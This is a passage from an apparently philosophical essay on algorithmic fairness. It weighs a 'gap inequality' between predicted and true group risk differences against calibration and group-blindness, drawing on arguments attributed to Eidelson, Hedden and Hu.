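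Both objections apply to predictions that satisfy the gap inequality, including those that match the true gap exactly, so they imply that the inequality is too permissive. If an accurate algorithm predicts default rates of 30% in one group and 20% in another, a lender who acts on the predictions may entrench the difference.

This does not mean that the lender should always approve more loans. Eidelson gives the example of a bank whose accurate criteria exclude most black mortgage applicants. If the bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the change could deepen the inequality. In that case, his argument would support keeping the original criteria, despite the larger disparity in lending.

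Nor does it mean that the predictions should be less accurate. Eidelson cites the view that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the best predictions and change how they are used, for example by setting different cut-offs. Hedden reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a congestion charge that is hard on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for people with low incomes. In insurance, a government could likewise help a high-risk group pay its premiums instead of requiring insurers to misstate its risk.

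### Necessary, sufficient or useful evidence

No one seriously defends the claim that the gap inequality is sufficient for fairness. Whether it is necessary is harder to decide. The most promising counterexample to its necessity is a group-blind model that makes the best use of its information. In the second warning-sign example, such a model predicted a gap of 14 points when the true gap was 8. Anyone who thinks fairness forbids using group membership might call this model fair and conclude that fairness does not require the inequality.

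Hedden describes a similar conflict between calibration and group-blindness. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. Only an algorithm that uses room membership can be calibrated within both rooms. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness, Hedden would give up blindness.

The gap inequality doesn't require this choice, because a group-blind model can always satisfy it by moving the scores closer together. In the warning-sign example, the model scored people with the sign at 55% and people without it at 20%. Scores of 46% and 26% would make the predicted gap 8 points. But people without the sign had a true risk of 20% in both groups, so the change would overstate their risk by 6 points to correct an error that came from other people's scores.

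Fairness probably does not always require this correction. A more defensible view is that when high scores are a burden, an exaggerated gap gives the higher-risk group a complaint, but other people's claims to an accurate score can sometimes outweigh it. On that view, fairness gives us a reason to satisfy the inequality but does not strictly require it.

The inequality is more informative when it fails than when it holds. If the predicted gap is exaggerated, the scores must be miscalibrated in at least one group. Unequal error rates do not imply this, since even the perfect scores in the coin case produced them. But an exaggerated gap does not identify the cause of the miscalibration. Hu argues that no statistical criterion can establish that an algorithm misjudged someone because of their group, so finding the cause requires examining how the model works and where its data came from.
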